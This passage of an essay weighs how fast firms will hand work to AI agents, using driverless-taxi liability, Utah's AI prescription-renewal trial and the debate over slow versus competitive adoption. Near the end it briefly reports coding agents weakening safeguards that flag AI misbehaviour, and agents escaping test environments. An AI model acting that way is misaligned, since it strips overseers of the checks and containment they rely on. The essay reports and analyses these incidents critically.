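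The question of who pays has a fairly good answer for driverless taxis, because the company that profits also owns the cars and chooses the software. California requires a company to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages before it tests or operates driverless cars. A pedestrian hit by one can recover money, but still suffers the injury and had no say in the decision to automate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

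In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah's AI policy office can agree to relax state rules for such experiments. The system asks patients about their condition, checks their prescription history, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. At launch it covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Each renewal cost $4.

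The list of drugs limits exposure, as an approved list of shares does for a trading agent. Confining the system to renewals also limits exposure, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it for some time. A program can also check a request for dangerous combinations or an unusual dose before it goes to the pharmacy, much as a pre-trade control checks an order before it goes to the exchange.

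Detection is the weakest point. If the system renews a blood-pressure drug for someone whose kidneys are failing, the harm may appear weeks later, and the patient may never connect it with the renewal. Money is also a poor measure of that harm. No record comparable to an exchange's shows whether a renewal was right, so the trial would need blood tests, hospital visits and follow-up calls.

Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could renew that class alone. This is like a trading firm starting a new strategy with small positions, but 250 renewals are too few to rule out rare errors. If doctors found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%. A system that made one serious error per 1,000 renewals on average would have a 78% chance of making none in the first 250. The true rate may be lower, and later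 renewals could show this if doctors keep reviewing a random sample after the system begins to work alone.

Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, so they differed in four. The 500 cases were not renewals, and a difference does not show which plan was right. It would be more useful to know how serious the four differences were, and whether the system had flagged those cases as uncertain.

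Switching the system off is easy, but some patients would then run out of medicine, and suddenly stopping some drugs, such as those for epilepsy, can be dangerous. The safe way to shut the system down is to pass every waiting request to a doctor or pharmacist, so the trial needs people ready to take over. Delay already harms patients who cannot get an appointment in time, so a fair test would count the missed doses the system prevents as well as the errors it makes.

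Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI system as a policy would cover a doctor. This moves part of the loss from errors to the company that gains from the system, and gives an insurer a reason to examine the error rate. But a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal would first have to discover the error and prove that it caused the harm, so many losses could still stay with patients.

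### How quickly firms will delegate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, expect strict tolerances to slow adoption. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A company learns how a system fails mainly by using it, but needs that knowledge before it can safely use the system widely.

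Waymo's history fits this well. Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, and the public could not hail one until 2020. Cruise expanded quickly and left the business after one terrible accident, so caution also made commercial sense. Utah's trial also fits, with its short list of drugs and its first 250 renewals.

The opposing view is that competition will push firms to use agents before there is proof that they are reliable, because a firm that waits may lose its customers to one that does not, as happened in high-frequency trading. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents that fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and said in a survey that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. Forecasts of very fast progress, such as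 the scenario *AI 2027*, assume that AI companies will race to automate their own research and that each improvement will speed up the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply about coding. In a paper with Rabanser and others, they observe that coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability because people review the output before it takes effect. Heavy use of an assistant is therefore no evidence that a company would let it work alone. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

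But review can gradually stop without anyone deciding to end it. As agents produce more code, engineers have less time for each change, and some will approve changes without reading them. Code may then have an official reviewer even though nobody is checking it. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A pre-trade control would have the same flaw if the trading software could edit it.

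Fast improvement could also narrow the disagreement. If the task lengths on the METR curve doubled every 3.6 months at every success rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on a task today would succeed 99% of the time in a little over two years, and 99.85% of the time about a year after that. A tolerance that seems likely to delay adoption for decades might then delay it for only a few years. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency barely improved over two years in which their average success rose quickly. Agents' performance on real work has also lagged behind their performance on the prepared tasks that the curve describes.

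Both views are probably right, but about different work. Companies are likely to delegate small invoices, routine code and the monitoring of computer systems quickly, because mistakes there do little damage and a program can catch many of them. Prescriptions and driving should move more slowly, because regulators control entry and the companies can be sued. Competition is most dangerous where a company can delegate without permission and leave others with the losses. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state described as at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from test environments. The state is asking a court to require safeguards. If it succeeds, the safeguards will come after the agents were already in use, much as the Market Access Rule came after automated trading had begun.
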